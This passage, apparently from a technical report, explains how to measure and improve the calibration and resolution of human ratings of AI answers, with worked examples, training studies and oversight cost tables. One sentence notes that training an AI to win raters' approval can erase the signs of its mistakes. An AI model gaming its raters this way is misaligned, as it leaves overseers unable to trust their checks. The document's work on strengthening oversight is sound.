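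Recalibration can still make the verdicts more accurate. Rater B gave the two groups of answers different numbers, but both numbers were above 0.5, so all 200 answers count as accepted, and 70% of those verdicts are right. Recalibration lowers the number for 80 of the answers to 0.40, so those answers count as rejected, and 78% of the verdicts are right.

### When the AI improves and the rater doesn't change

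A map describes the answers that the analyst used to fit it, and it can go out of date even if the rater's behaviour never changes. Suppose a new version of the AI is right 90% of the time instead of 70%. Rater B still gives 0.95 to 77% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and 0.80 to the rest. Of 700 new answers, 630 are right and 70 are wrong, and Rater B's ratings come out as follows:

| Stated probability | Right | Wrong | Share right | Share right with the old AI |
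|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 486 | 14 | 97.2% | 90% |
| 0.80 | 144 | 56 | 72% | 40% |

The scores change a good deal:

| | Old AI | New AI |
|---|---|---|
| REL | 0.0655 | 0.0022 |
| RES | 0.060 | 0.013 |
| UNC | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Brier score, stated numbers | 0.2155 | 0.079 |
| Brier score, map fitted to the old AI | 0.15 | 0.110 |
| AUC | 0.786 | 0.786 |

Rater B now looks well calibrated, although nobody has trained them and they respond to right and wrong answers exactly as before. Calibration therefore depends on both the rater and the cases they rate. It makes no sense to certify a rater as calibrated on one system's output and then have them rate a different system's.

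Rater B's resolution (RES) has fallen by nearly four-fifths, which an overseer might mistake for carelessness. RES depends on the base rate, and it can't exceed 0.09 when 90% of the answers are right, so AUC is the better measure for comparing the rater's work before and after the upgrade.

The old map still turns 0.80 into 0.40, though 72% of the answers rated 0.80 are now right. An overseer who uses it would reject 144 right answers to avoid 56 wrong ones. The mapped ratings score 0.110, which is worse than the uncorrected ratings and worse than the 0.09 a rater would get by saying 0.9 every time.

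If only the base rate has changed, the overseer can update the map without refitting it. Using Bayes' rule, the overseer multiplies the odds of each recalibrated probability by the new odds that an answer is right, divided by the old odds. Here the odds rose from 7/3 to 9, so the multiplier is about 3.86. A recalibrated probability of 0.40 has odds of 2/3, which become about 2.57, or a probability of 0.72. In a logistic map, this update adds 1.35 to a and leaves b unchanged.

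The update needs an estimate of the new base rate, which the overseer can get by labelling a random sample of answers. A hundred labels may not be enough. If 90 of the 100 answers are right, the 95% Wilson interval for the AI's accuracy runs from 83% to 94%, and the corrected value for a rating of 0.80 could be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.83.

It also assumes that the rater responds to right and wrong answers as before, which is doubtful if the remaining errors are harder to spot. Suppose Rater B now gives 0.95 to half of the new AI's wrong answers instead of a fifth. The AUC drops to 0.64, but REL falls further, to 0.0002, because 93% of the answers rated 0.95 are right, as are 80% of those rated 0.80. Rater B would look almost perfectly calibrated despite having become much worse at finding errors, and an overseer who checked only calibration after an upgrade would miss the decline.

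Changes to the questions, the instructions or the raters' tools can have similar effects. A safe routine is to label a small random sample of answers continuously and refit the map after any such change.

### Showing people their own calibration

An overseer can train raters to correct their own numbers instead of correcting the numbers for them. Psychologists have tried this since at least the 1950s. In a 1980 study, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions. After each session, they showed people their calibration graphs and discussed them for a few minutes. People's calibration improved, and nearly all of the improvement came right after the first session.

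Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) took this to suggest that people had learned to make simple adjustments to the size of the numbers they gave. If so, they were doing in their heads roughly what a recalibration map does. Pulford and Colman (1997), in *Overconfidence*, point out that there were only 12 participants, all acquaintances of the experimenters. Those who were already well calibrated did not improve, and the improvement carried over to only some other tasks.

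Stone and Opel (2000) provide the clearest comparison of training methods in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked for the probability, from 0 to 100% in steps of 10, that each work came from the later of two periods. Each student rated 100 slides before the training and 100 different ones after it. Half the slides were hard, meaning between 30% and 70% of students in an earlier test had chosen the right period.

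In between, 29 students got feedback on their performance. An experimenter showed each of them their own calibration graph, explained it for two to five minutes and advised them to avoid extreme ratings where these had gone wrong. Another 30 students heard a half-hour lecture on the art of the four periods and practised on 20 slides. The remaining 25 did an unrelated task. The average results for hard slides, before and after, were as follows:

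| Training | Overconfidence | REL | RES | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on performance | 0.188 to 0.106 | 0.095 to 0.067 | 0.048 to 0.039 | 56% to 58% |
| Art history lecture | 0.176 to 0.184 | 0.094 to 0.090 | 0.054 to 0.092 | 57% to 71% |
| None | 0.188 to 0.168 | 0.094 to 0.093 | 0.055 to 0.056 | 58% to 60% |

Feedback nearly halved students' overconfidence, mostly because some stopped saying 0% and 100%, but it didn't help them tell the periods apart. The lecture raised resolution by about 70% and didn't reduce overconfidence.

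The lecture also increased the students' overconfidence on easy slides from 4 percentage points to 11. Their accuracy rose from 74% to 81%, but their confidence rose even more. Stone and Opel suspect that the lecture presented the features of each period too much like firm rules, so the students thought they had learned more than they had. Teaching raters about a subject without showing them their results could make their confidence less trustworthy in the same way.

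Some of the differences are less certain than the table suggests. Compared with the untrained group, the drop in overconfidence after feedback was barely statistically significant for hard slides and not significant for easy ones. On easy slides, the untrained group's resolution also rose, and the lecture group's gain was not clearly larger. Each student rated only 50 hard slides on an 11-point scale, so sampling noise could add about 0.04 to both REL and RES. This noise should mostly cancel when comparing scores before and after training, except that students who stop using the extreme ratings have fewer groups and so less noise in both terms. The changes in overconfidence and accuracy don't have this problem, and they are consistent with the changes in REL and RES.

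### A study with the opposite result

*Performance feedback improves the resolution of confidence judgments* (Sharp, Cutler and Penrod, 1988) seems to contradict this. For four weeks, some participants received a detailed statistical breakdown of their performance on a similar test the week before, while others received no feedback. The feedback improved resolution but not calibration.

Stone and Opel think the rise in resolution scores may be an artefact. The participants had to come up with their own answers and left more than a third of the questions blank, so each person had few ratings to analyse. If feedback led them to use more levels of confidence, sampling noise would have raised their resolution scores even if they had learned nothing.

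*The effects of subject-defined categories on judgmental accuracy in confidence assessment tasks* (Browne, Curley and Benson, 1999) describes an experiment that fits this explanation. Sixty people sorted questions into as many categories of confidence as they liked. With more categories, calibration generally got worse and resolution better, while overall accuracy stayed the same. If the finer categories had carried much real information, overall accuracy should have improved. This makes Sharp and colleagues' study weak evidence that feedback on performance improves resolution, though it doesn't prove that their result was noise. Anyone who repeats such a study should use the corrected RES or the AUC.

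### Warnings and answer-by-answer feedback

Warning people about overconfidence takes less work than making each of them a calibration graph. Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999), in *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It*, tested warnings on 96 students who answered questions about a film clip. Beforehand, some read that they had been overconfident on an earlier quiz, some read that most people are overconfident, and the rest got no warning. Average confidence was 56% with either kind of warning and 69% without, and overconfidence was 6 points instead of 17. But neither the score for calibration at each level of confidence nor resolution improved, so the warned students had apparently lowered their confidence without learning which answers to be less confident about.

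Stone says in his lecture slides, *Training to Improve Judgmental Expertise by Using Decompositions of Judgment Accuracy Measures*, that general advice seems to have little effect on forecasters, presumably because they think it doesn't apply to them. In his more specific sample feedback, he tells a baseball forecaster that the home team won only 40% of the time when the forecaster was 100% sure of a home win, and he recommends fewer such predictions. Someone rating AI answers could similarly be told, "When you said 95%, the answer was right 70% of the time."

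Telling people after each question whether they were right is easier still, but less dependable. Pulford and Colman gave this feedback to half of 150 students answering 20 trivia questions and found no significant effect on overconfidence. *Context, Feedback, and the Calibration and Resolution of Confidence in Perceptual Judgments* (1997) reports that such feedback improved calibration when the task was hard and worsened it when the task was easy. In another experiment, five practice questions that looked easy but were hard turned overconfidence into slight underconfidence on the next 30 questions.

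Practice cases teach raters how often to expect errors. If a trainer fills a practice set with an AI's most deceptive mistakes, raters may learn to doubt the AI too much. If the set comes from an old version of the AI, they will learn an outdated error rate.

Training can also invalidate a map already in use. Suppose feedback teaches Rater B to say 0.40 where they used to say 0.80, and the AI hasn't changed. The new number is exactly right, but the old logistic map would turn it into 0.03. After any training, the overseer should stop using the old map and collect new labels.

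### An hour of training in a forecasting tournament

Laboratory studies last a few hours or weeks, but Moore and colleagues followed 2,860 volunteers who made 494,552 forecasts over three years. The 344 questions concerned world events, such as who would win an election in Taiwan, and were part of a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training. The training covered probability, overconfidence, averaging several opinions and looking up how often similar events had happened, and included a practice test with feedback.

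| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training mainly lowered confidence, while teamwork mainly raised accuracy. The effect of the hour's training lasted through the following year, but people with two or three years of experience were no better calibrated than people with one. Everyone could see their Brier scores as questions closed, so seeing scores regularly doesn't seem to have been enough to keep improving calibration.

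Individual overconfidence varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of 7 to 13 points, though part of that is noise. A trained team member could easily be 10 points overconfident, even though the group as a whole was almost perfectly calibrated. The forecasters were also volunteers who often spent several hours a week on their research, and an organisation's raters may put in less effort.

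### Calibrating people who work with an AI

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, CHI 2024) tested calibration training on people who get advice from an AI. In the first of its three studies, 94 people predicted from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 20 profiles, they made a prediction, stated their confidence from 50% to 100%, saw the AI's prediction and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on 15 of the 20.

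People with a higher ECE made more wrong final decisions, both when the AI was wrong (over-reliance, r = 0.34) and when it was right (under-reliance, r = 0.40). These correlations don't show that miscalibration causes bad decisions, because people who are worse at the task tend to be more overconfident and to make more mistakes of both kinds. With only 20 ratings per person, much of the measured ECE is noise. Even a perfectly calibrated person who is right 70% of the time would have an average ECE of about 0.18 with five bins.

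The second study left out the AI and compared three ways of improving people's confidence ratings:

- Thinking of the opposite: before stating their confidence, people wrote down which features of the profile favoured the other prediction and why theirs might be wrong.
- Betting: people staked coins worth real money on their predictions.
- Feedback: people saw the right answer after each prediction, whether they had been over- or underconfident, and later a graph of their calibration.

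Thinking of the opposite and receiving feedback both brought confidence closer to accuracy than in a control group. People found thinking of the opposite more demanding than feedback and liked it less. It resembles a method tested in 1980 by Koriat and colleagues, who found that writing down reasons against one's answer reduced overconfidence but writing down reasons in favour did not. The betting rule was not proper, because a winning bet gained the same amount that a losing bet lost, so anyone who was more than 50% sure could maximise their expected earnings by betting as much as possible.

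In the third study, people whose confidence the researchers had calibrated rejected correct AI advice less often and performed better overall, but they accepted wrong advice as often as before. We would expect this if calibration mostly makes overconfident people less sure of themselves, and so readier to follow the AI, without teaching them to recognize when it is wrong. Participants rated their confidence in their own predictions, so the study is only indirect evidence about raters who judge an AI's answer directly.

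### What raises resolution

In the studies that measured resolution most convincingly, it rose when people learned about the cases they were judging. This happened with the art history lecture and in a 1977 experiment in which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff let people study samples of European and American handwriting. Those who studied the samples identified 71% of new ones correctly, compared with 51% for people without the training, and had better resolution. Li and Steyvers similarly say that Platt scaling often improves an AI model's calibration, but that better separating its right predictions from its wrong ones typically requires changing the model or its training.

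The equivalent for people who rate AI answers is to learn how the AI tends to fail in their subject, such as which kinds of legal citation it invents. A lecture on the law would also help if raters then see how their confidence compares with their results.

Reading more can make people much more confident but hardly more accurate. This happened in a 1965 study in which clinical psychologists and students answered questions about a patient as they read more about his life. In the forecasting tournament, however, accuracy and confidence both rose as a question's closing date approached, because the incoming news bore directly on the outcome.

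Time and tools help when they give raters this second kind of evidence. Online research did so to some extent in the study by Recchia and colleagues. A tool that runs a program's tests, or finds the passage an answer claims to quote, can reveal failures that a rater might miss by reading. Wording that reflects the AI's confidence also helped people in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. But training an AI to win raters' approval can remove the signs that used to reveal its mistakes.

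Stone suggests letting forecasters share what they know, through a database of relevant questions and answers or by asking one another questions. Raters could do the same, for instance by recording each confirmed error and how someone found it.

If Rater B read the 80 low-rated answers more closely, as in the earlier example, resolution would rise from 0.060 to 0.096, a 60% increase. An overseer who pays for this extra reading should also budget for new labels, because Rater B would then use three ratings and the old map covers only two of them.

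## Which property each oversight task needs

Recalibration and training both use up experts' time, and an overseer who knows what the ratings are for can often skip one of them.

| Use of the ratings | Calibration | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the AI's overall error rate | needed only on average | not needed |
| Sending a fixed number of answers to experts | not needed | needed, as a ranking |
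| Accepting answers above a fixed probability | needed near the threshold | needed |
| Combining raters or weighting training labels | needed across the scale | needed |
| Choosing between a person's answer and an AI's | needed, unless labelled answers set the cut-off | needed |
| Preventing rare, severe errors | needed at the top of the scale | needed at the top of the scale |

### Estimating the overall error rate

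The estimated share of wrong answers is one minus the average rating. Rater A rates all 200 answers 0.70, which implies 60 errors, the actual number. Rater B's ratings average 0.89, which implies only 22. Estimating this share is the only task in the table that a constant rater can do as well as any other rater.

Estimating an error rate seldom requires confidence ratings. To check whether a rater's average confidence is right, the overseer needs labelled answers, and a random sample of those gives the error rate directly. The ratings save work only if the rater's average was accurate on earlier answers and nothing important has changed since.

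Resolution can reduce the number of labels needed, though. If the overseer samples separately from Rater B's two groups, in proportion to their size, only the variation within groups adds noise to the estimate. That variation is 0.15 per answer instead of 0.21, so a hundred labels drawn this way give as precise an estimate as 140 drawn from the whole set. Rater B's numbers are too high, but that doesn't affect this result.

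### Sending a fixed number of answers to experts

Suppose an expert check costs 1 and catches every error, while an error that nobody catches costs 4. The overseer checks the lowest-rated answers first and chooses at random among ties. The average results for three budgets are as follows:

| Checks | Errors found, Rater A | Total cost, Rater A | Errors found, Rater B | Total cost, Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
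| 40 | 12 | 232 | 24 | 184 |
| 80 | 24 | 224 | 48 | 128 |
| 120 | 36 | 216 | 52 | 152 |

With 80 checks, the overseer finds twice as many errors using Rater B's ratings as using Rater A's. Rater B's rating of 0.80 is twice the true frequency of 0.40, but this doesn't matter here because the overseer uses only the order of the ratings.

The overseer can't tell from the order of the queue how many answers to check. For Rater B, 80 is the best of the three budgets, and going on to 120 would spend 40 more to catch four errors worth 16 in total. To decide when to stop, the overseer needs to know roughly how likely the next answer is to be wrong, which is a question of calibration.

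The AUC measures the whole ordering, but a fixed budget of checks reaches only the lowest-ranked answers. The share of all errors that the checks would find is a more direct measure. For Rater B, 80 checks would find 80% of the errors. An overseer rechecking the rater's verdicts instead of the AI's answers should rank by verdict confidence.

### Accepting answers above a threshold

If the budget isn't fixed, the overseer can decide about each answer separately. Accepting an answer that has probability p of being right gives an average loss of 4(1 − p), and checking it gives a loss of 1. Accepting gives the smaller average loss when p is above 0.75, so a sensible rule is to accept every answer rated 0.75 or more and check the rest.

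Under this rule, Rater A's rating of 0.70 means that experts check all 200 answers, at a cost of 200. Rater B's stated numbers are all above 0.75, so the overseer accepts everything, and the 60 errors cost 240, more than ignoring the ratings and checking every answer. After recalibration, Rater B's numbers are 0.90 and 0.40. The overseer accepts 120 answers, 12 of which are wrong, and has the other 80 checked, for a total cost of 128. That is 72 less than checking every answer. Rater B's resolution makes this saving possible, but the threshold rule achieves it only after recalibration.

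The saving depends on the stakes. If a missed error costs L, the threshold is 1 − 1/L, which gives these total costs:

| Cost of a missed error | Threshold | Rater A | Rater B, stated | Rater B, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 200 | 240 | 128 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 200 | 176 | 176 |
| 12 | 0.917 | 200 | 224 | 200 |

When a missed error carries a loss of 8, Rater B's miscalibration is harmless, because the stated 0.80 and the true 0.40 are both below the threshold, and the stated 0.95 and the true 0.90 are both above it. When the loss is 12, the threshold lies between 0.90 and 0.95, and the small error at the top of the scale adds 24 to the total loss. Miscalibration does harm when the stated confidence and the observed frequency fall on opposite sides of the threshold. An overall figure such as the ECE can't show whether they do, so the overseer should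 collect labels mainly for ratings near the threshold.

Resolution has no value in the first and last rows because the best decision is the same for every answer, however confident Rater B is in it. If errors are minor enough, it is best to accept all the answers, and if they are serious enough, it is best to check them all.

An overseer who doesn't yet know the stakes can use the Brier score, because it averages over them. Suppose accepting a wrong answer carries a loss of t and checking a right one carries a loss of 1 − t. If p is the rated probability that the answer is right, accepting has the lower expected loss when p is above t. Averaged over all values of t from 0 to 1, the loss is p²/2 if the answer is wrong and (1 − p)²/2 if it is right. Both are half the squared difference between the rating and the outcome, which is the quantity the Brier score averages.

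### What calibration guarantees

Applying the threshold rule to a calibrated rater's numbers does at least as well, on average, as either checking every answer or accepting every answer. For answers rated p, checking has a loss of 1 per answer and accepting has an average loss of L(1 − p). Following the rule means taking the action with the smaller loss at each rating, so the total loss can't be higher, on average, than under either uniform policy. The same argument covers any set of actions whose losses depend on whether the answer is right.

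This guarantee is modest. Rater A meets it by just matching the best uniform policy, which is to check everything for 200. Without calibration, relying on a rater's stated numbers can be worse than that policy, as it is for Rater B at 240.

Recalibration also uses all the information in the ratings. Bröcker proved that the recalibrated forecast has the best average score of all forecasts derivable from the original. In the cost example, no reworking of Rater B's two numbers can bring the total below 128 without new information about individual answers.

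One calibrated rater is at least as good as another for every user exactly when the first is sufficient for the second, meaning that the first rater's numbers can be used to reproduce the behaviour of the second's. An overseer with the first rater's numbers can then make the same decisions as one with the second's, at the same average loss, or make better ones. The statistician David Blackwell proved the converse in the early 1950s, that if one source of information is at least as useful as another in every decision, it must be sufficient for the other.

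Where neither rater is sufficient, the choice depends on the stakes. An earlier section described two calibrated raters who scored the same 200 answers. The first was certain and correct about 40 of them and said 0.5 for the rest. The second said 0.75 for half the answers and 0.25 for the other half. If a missed error counts as a loss of 2, following the first rater gives a total loss of 180 and following the second gives 150. If it counts as a loss of 4, the total is still 180 for the first rater but rises to 200 for the second. The second rater has the better Brier score, so an overseer with the higher stakes who chose by Brier score would pick the worse rater for the task.

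### The price of a strict error limit

Some overseers can't check answers at all and can only withhold the doubtful ones. They can discard many right answers this way if the confidence scores have only ordinary resolution, even when calibration is nearly perfect. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, where the AUC was 0.71, cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. The researchers generated 25,000 answers and drew confidence scores for the right ones from a distribution weighted towards 1 and for the wrong ones from a distribution weighted towards 0, with a large overlap. They then recalibrated the scores by isotonic regression, so that only the overlap could make right and wrong answers hard to separate.

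At an AUC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. It fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more, which Yona and colleagues describe as far above the AUC of any method reported so far for questions that need a lot of factual knowledge.

The 5% is a share of all questions, including unanswered ones. About 12% of the answers still given are wrong. On the same two curves, lowering that 12% to 5% would mean discarding about 97% of the right answers.

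The simulation concerns a language model's confidence in its own answers, but the same arithmetic applies to a person's ratings. If the ratings of right and wrong answers follow two normal curves with the same spread, the loss at an AUC of 0.71 is again 52%. At an AUC of 0.59, about that of the people in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the loss is 70%.

The share of right answers an overseer loses in meeting an error limit doesn't depend on the AUC alone. Take the subject-average rater and the careful reader from an earlier section, who judged 200 answers, 50 of them wrong. A limit of 5% of all questions allows ten errors. With the subject-average rater, whose AUC is 0.70, the overseer meets the limit by accepting only the history answers, which loses 40% of the right answers. (Those ten errors are 10% of the accepted answers, the figure given earlier.) The careful reader has an AUC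 of 0.80 but gave 0.9 to 150 answers, 15 of them wrong. The overseer has to drop a third of these at random, which also loses 40% of the right answers. With a limit of 7.5%, the overseer loses only 10% of the right answers using the careful reader's ratings, and 35% using the subject-average rater's.

Yona and colleagues object to both the AUC and the ECE because neither shows how many right answers are lost at the error rate someone has to meet. They therefore advise researchers to plot the whole curve of right answers kept against errors let through, which is closely related to the risk–coverage curve in machine learning.

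### Combining raters and weighting labels

Suppose half of an AI's answers are right and three raters judge one answer independently. Two accept it with a verdict confidence of 0.6, and the third rejects it with 0.9. If all three are calibrated, the odds that the answer is right are 1.5 × 1.5 ÷ 9, or 0.25, a probability of 0.2, so the overseer should reject it. But if the third rater's confident rejections are right only 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 and the probability is 0.6. An overseer who took the third rater's 0.9 at face value would then reject an answer they should accept.

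Resolution matters when an overseer weights votes by confidence, because a rater who always says 0.7 gets the same weight on every answer. The vote still counts, but the confidence adds nothing to what the overseer could learn from the rater's overall accuracy.

Multiplying odds also assumes that the raters' mistakes are unrelated, which is often false. The combined number therefore needs its own calibration check, even if every rater has passed one. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, for example, the combined votes were overconfident.

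Training raises the same two problems. A model trained to predict ratings by minimising squared error learns the average rating for each kind of answer. If it is trained on Rater A's ratings, it gives every answer 0.70, so it can't help pick better answers. If it is trained on Rater B's, it can separate the two groups, but it scores the worse group at 0.80. If the developer keeps every answer scored above 0.75 as an example of good work, the 48 errors in that group go into the training data. Keeping the best-scoring 60% would avoid this, because that rule depends only on how the answers rank.

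### Choosing between a person's answer and an AI's

Li and Steyvers modelled a person who gets an adviser's answer and confidence and must either follow the advice or keep their own answer. The adviser is right with probability θ. Its confidence, in log odds, follows one normal curve when it is right and another when it is wrong. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is d, and the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the simplest case the person is right with a constant probability c and knows it. If the person follows the adviser whenever its chance of being right, given its confidence, is at least c, the final accuracy is

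c[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)]

where r = (logit c − logit θ)/d − d/2, and logit means log odds. The first part covers the cases in which the person keeps their own answer, and the second covers those in which they rightly follow the adviser. The formula treats the two sides' mistakes as unrelated.

Li and Steyvers tested the idea on 110 people recruited online. In each of 100 trials, a participant watched coloured dots drift down the screen for three seconds and named the most common colour. The participant then saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, could change their own answer, and then learned the correct answer. Each participant had one of five assistants. The last column of the table applies the formula to a person who is right 55% of the time, the participants' average without help.

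| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The last assistant was right 11 percentage points less often than the others, yet it helped people more than the three with lower AUCs did. The differences are statistically clear, although each group had only 21 to 23 people. With three of the assistants, people did worse than the formula predicts, which is expected because the formula describes someone who uses the advice perfectly. Participants got feedback after every trial, so they could learn what the assistant's numbers meant. Without that feedback, miscalibrated confidence would probably have done more harm.

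A person with nothing to contribute, such as someone who is nearly always wrong, should follow every recommendation, so a less accurate adviser can't be better for them.

The formula also applies when a human rater supplies the confidence. Suppose an AI is right 66% of the time, a rater with an AUC of 0.59 says how likely each answer is to be right, and the overseer can fall back on a second source that is right 55% of the time. The best possible accuracy is 66.3%, barely above the AI's own. Resolution can still be worth more than accuracy with human raters, but the large gains don't carry over, because they came from AUCs much higher than people have achieved when judging AI answers.

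Realistic tasks give mixed results. At Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues collected human and AI ratings of 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini model. The AI rater was a fact-checking model. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority of several human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, people got 71.3% right and the AI 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when they could also see search results and quotations that the AI had found.

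Jain and colleagues credit the gain partly to the AI's fairly good calibration. But they chose the cut-off of 0.62 by checking which cut-offs worked best on these same sentences, so any confidence measure that ranked the sentences in the same order would have given the same result. Calibration would have mattered if they had needed to set the cut-off in advance. Choosing it afterwards also inflates the result a little, though a range of cut-offs below 0.74 beat the AI alone.

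The arrangement needed to be revisited as the raters got better. In a later round, individual raters were right 82.7% of the time without help, up from 75.1%. Showing them the evidence no longer made a clear difference, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

Xu and colleagues recalibrated both human and AI confidence, then used it to choose between the human's answer and the AI's. This gained only 0.4 points over the AI alone, a difference their study was far too small to confirm. A perfect selector would have gained almost nine points. Their best rules chose the AI's answer on nearly every question, because the AI's confidence was much the same whether it was right or wrong. On the questions about deception, every measure of the AI's confidence had an AUC of about 0.50.

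The largest test so far of using confidence to choose between human and AI answers had more room for improvement but did no better. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI's plan was safe or its message deceptive. Majorities of three unassisted people were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, was right 65.3% of the time. They often erred on different items, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, recalibration method and source of answers. Even when they chose, for each combination, the selection rule that did best on the test items, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source.

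Weak resolution explains much of this. For stated confidence, the AUC was 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For agreement among the three people, it was 0.64. Recalibration lowered the AIs' ECE to between 0.04 and 0.09 over all the items, but within single datasets it stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. Some of that is probably sampling noise, since several datasets are small, but an overseer usually works on one kind of task at a time and so faces the within-dataset error. A rule that can't separate the cases treats them all the same way, as an overseer does with Rater A. One fitted rule chose Gemini on every item and missed all 418 cases in which people could have corrected it.

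### Rare, severe errors

An average over all answers gives little information about mistakes that are rare and very serious. Suppose Raters E and F each judge the same 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and an overseer checks every answer rated below 0.9.

| | Rater E | Rater F |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 980 at 0.99 | 882 at 0.99, 98 at 0.80 |
| Wrong answers | 18 at 0.20, 2 at 0.99 | 20 at 0.80 |
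| AUC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| ECE | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Errors rated 0.9 or above | 2 | 0 |
| Checks | 18 | 118 |
| Total cost if a missed error costs 4 | 26 | 118 |
| Total cost if a missed error costs 1,000 | 2,018 | 118 |

Raters E and F have identical AUCs and nearly identical ECEs. Rater E is the better choice for routine work but a terrible one if a single miss could be a disaster. The count of confident mistakes distinguishes the two raters, so an overseer worried about severe errors should report it separately. Rater F's reluctance to say 0.99 may be a deliberate policy of the kind Steyvers and Peters describe.

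Such counts need a lot of data. If an expert checks n confidently accepted answers and finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. Showing that fewer than one in 1,000 are wrong therefore takes about 3,000 checks with no errors found. Planting known errors among the answers takes less work. If a rater gives none of 60 planted errors a high rating, they probably pass fewer than 5% of such errors. But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the rate for real errors could be higher.

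Shi and colleagues found a case in which confident errors escaped review. One of their rules sampled five answers from the AI and used their level of agreement as the AI's confidence, with ties going to the AI. On unsafe plans, the AI sometimes gave the same wrong verdict all five times, which blocked 39 human corrections of Sonnet and 18 of Gemini. Better human ratings wouldn't have helped, because the rule followed a unanimous AI however sure the people were.

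### Which property to improve first

In most of these tasks there is a good case for working on resolution first. Resolution limits how much the overseer can gain, and a few dozen labels can often repair calibration afterwards, whereas no amount of relabelling would have helped Rater A. Similarly, Xu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both recalibrated their confidence scores and gained almost nothing, because the scores didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough.

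Calibration matters more than resolution when a safety argument depends on the probability itself. Suppose a company argues that only one in a million harmful actions will get through three independent reviews, because each review misses 1% of them. If each review really misses 5%, the figure is 125 in a million. Even an excellent ranking of the actions by risk might not reveal this error, and the company can't wait for enough disasters to correct the estimate.

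Repairing calibration afterwards also requires labels from the whole confidence scale, but the threshold rule tends to leave high-confidence answers unlabeled. An overseer who follows recalibrated Rater B sends the 80 doubtful answers to experts and publishes the other 120, so all the new labels come from the doubtful group. If the AI starts making a kind of mistake that Rater B finds convincing, the share of correct answers among those rated 0.95 could fall from 90% to 70% without anybody noticing.

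A random audit of the accepted answers would reveal a decline in their accuracy. Checking 20 of the 120 adds 20 in checking costs but saves 8 by catching two errors on average, so the total cost rises from 128 to 140, still far below the 200 for checking everything. If the overseer investigates whenever an audit finds five or more errors, a fall in accuracy to 70% triggers an investigation about three times in four. False alarms occur in about 4% of audits. Because each audit uses new answers, a decline that one audit misses is likely to show up in the next.
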